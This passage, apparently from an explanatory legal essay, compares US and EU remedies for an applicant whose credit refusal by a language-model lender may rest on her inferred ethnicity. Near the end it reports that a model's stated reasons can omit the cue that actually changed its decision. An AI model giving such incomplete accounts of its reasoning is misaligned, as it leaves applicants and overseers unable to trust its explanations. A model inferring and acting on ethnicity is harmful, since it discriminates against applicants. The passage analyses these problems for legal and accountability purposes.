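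In the United States, she would have a strong case if the lender had chosen these cues because of the groups they indicate. Otherwise, the federal credit rules no longer help her. She could ask a court to reject the CFPB's reading of the Act, or rely on state law if her state recognises disparate impact in lending. If she had applied for a mortgage, she could also use the Fair Housing Act. The lender must tell her the main reasons for the refusal, so she might learn that her district counted against her, but not whether the model had used it as a sign of ethnicity.

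If she could prove that the model had inferred her ethnicity and acted on it, the outcome would be uncertain. The lender could deny intending this. But the official commentary also forbids credit-scoring systems to use any protected attribute except age as a variable, and leaves open whether an estimate inside a language model counts as such a variable. The lender's position would be weaker if it had run an experiment like the one by Karvonen and Marks, found that removing the race direction changed its decisions, and kept using the unedited model.

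In the EU, she wouldn't need to prove that the lender intended to discriminate. If the model approved fewer members of her group because of where they live or work, the lender would have to justify using those cues. If her own payment record predicted default just as well, the lender would struggle to show that it needed the cues.

She could also object to the guess. At 80%, the district and employer together reveal more than most addresses, but a court would still have to decide whether that is enough. If the model had recorded her likely ethnicity, the lender would need an exception under the GDPR, and even her consent might not help. The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive requires member states to keep specially protected data out of creditworthiness assessments, under national rules due to apply from November 20, 2026.

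She could find out more about the decision than an American applicant could. In 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. In February 2025, it held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how such a system used their data. A lender that uses a language model may be unable to give a reliable explanation, because the model's stated reasons can omit the cue that changed its decision, as in Wong's triage experiment.
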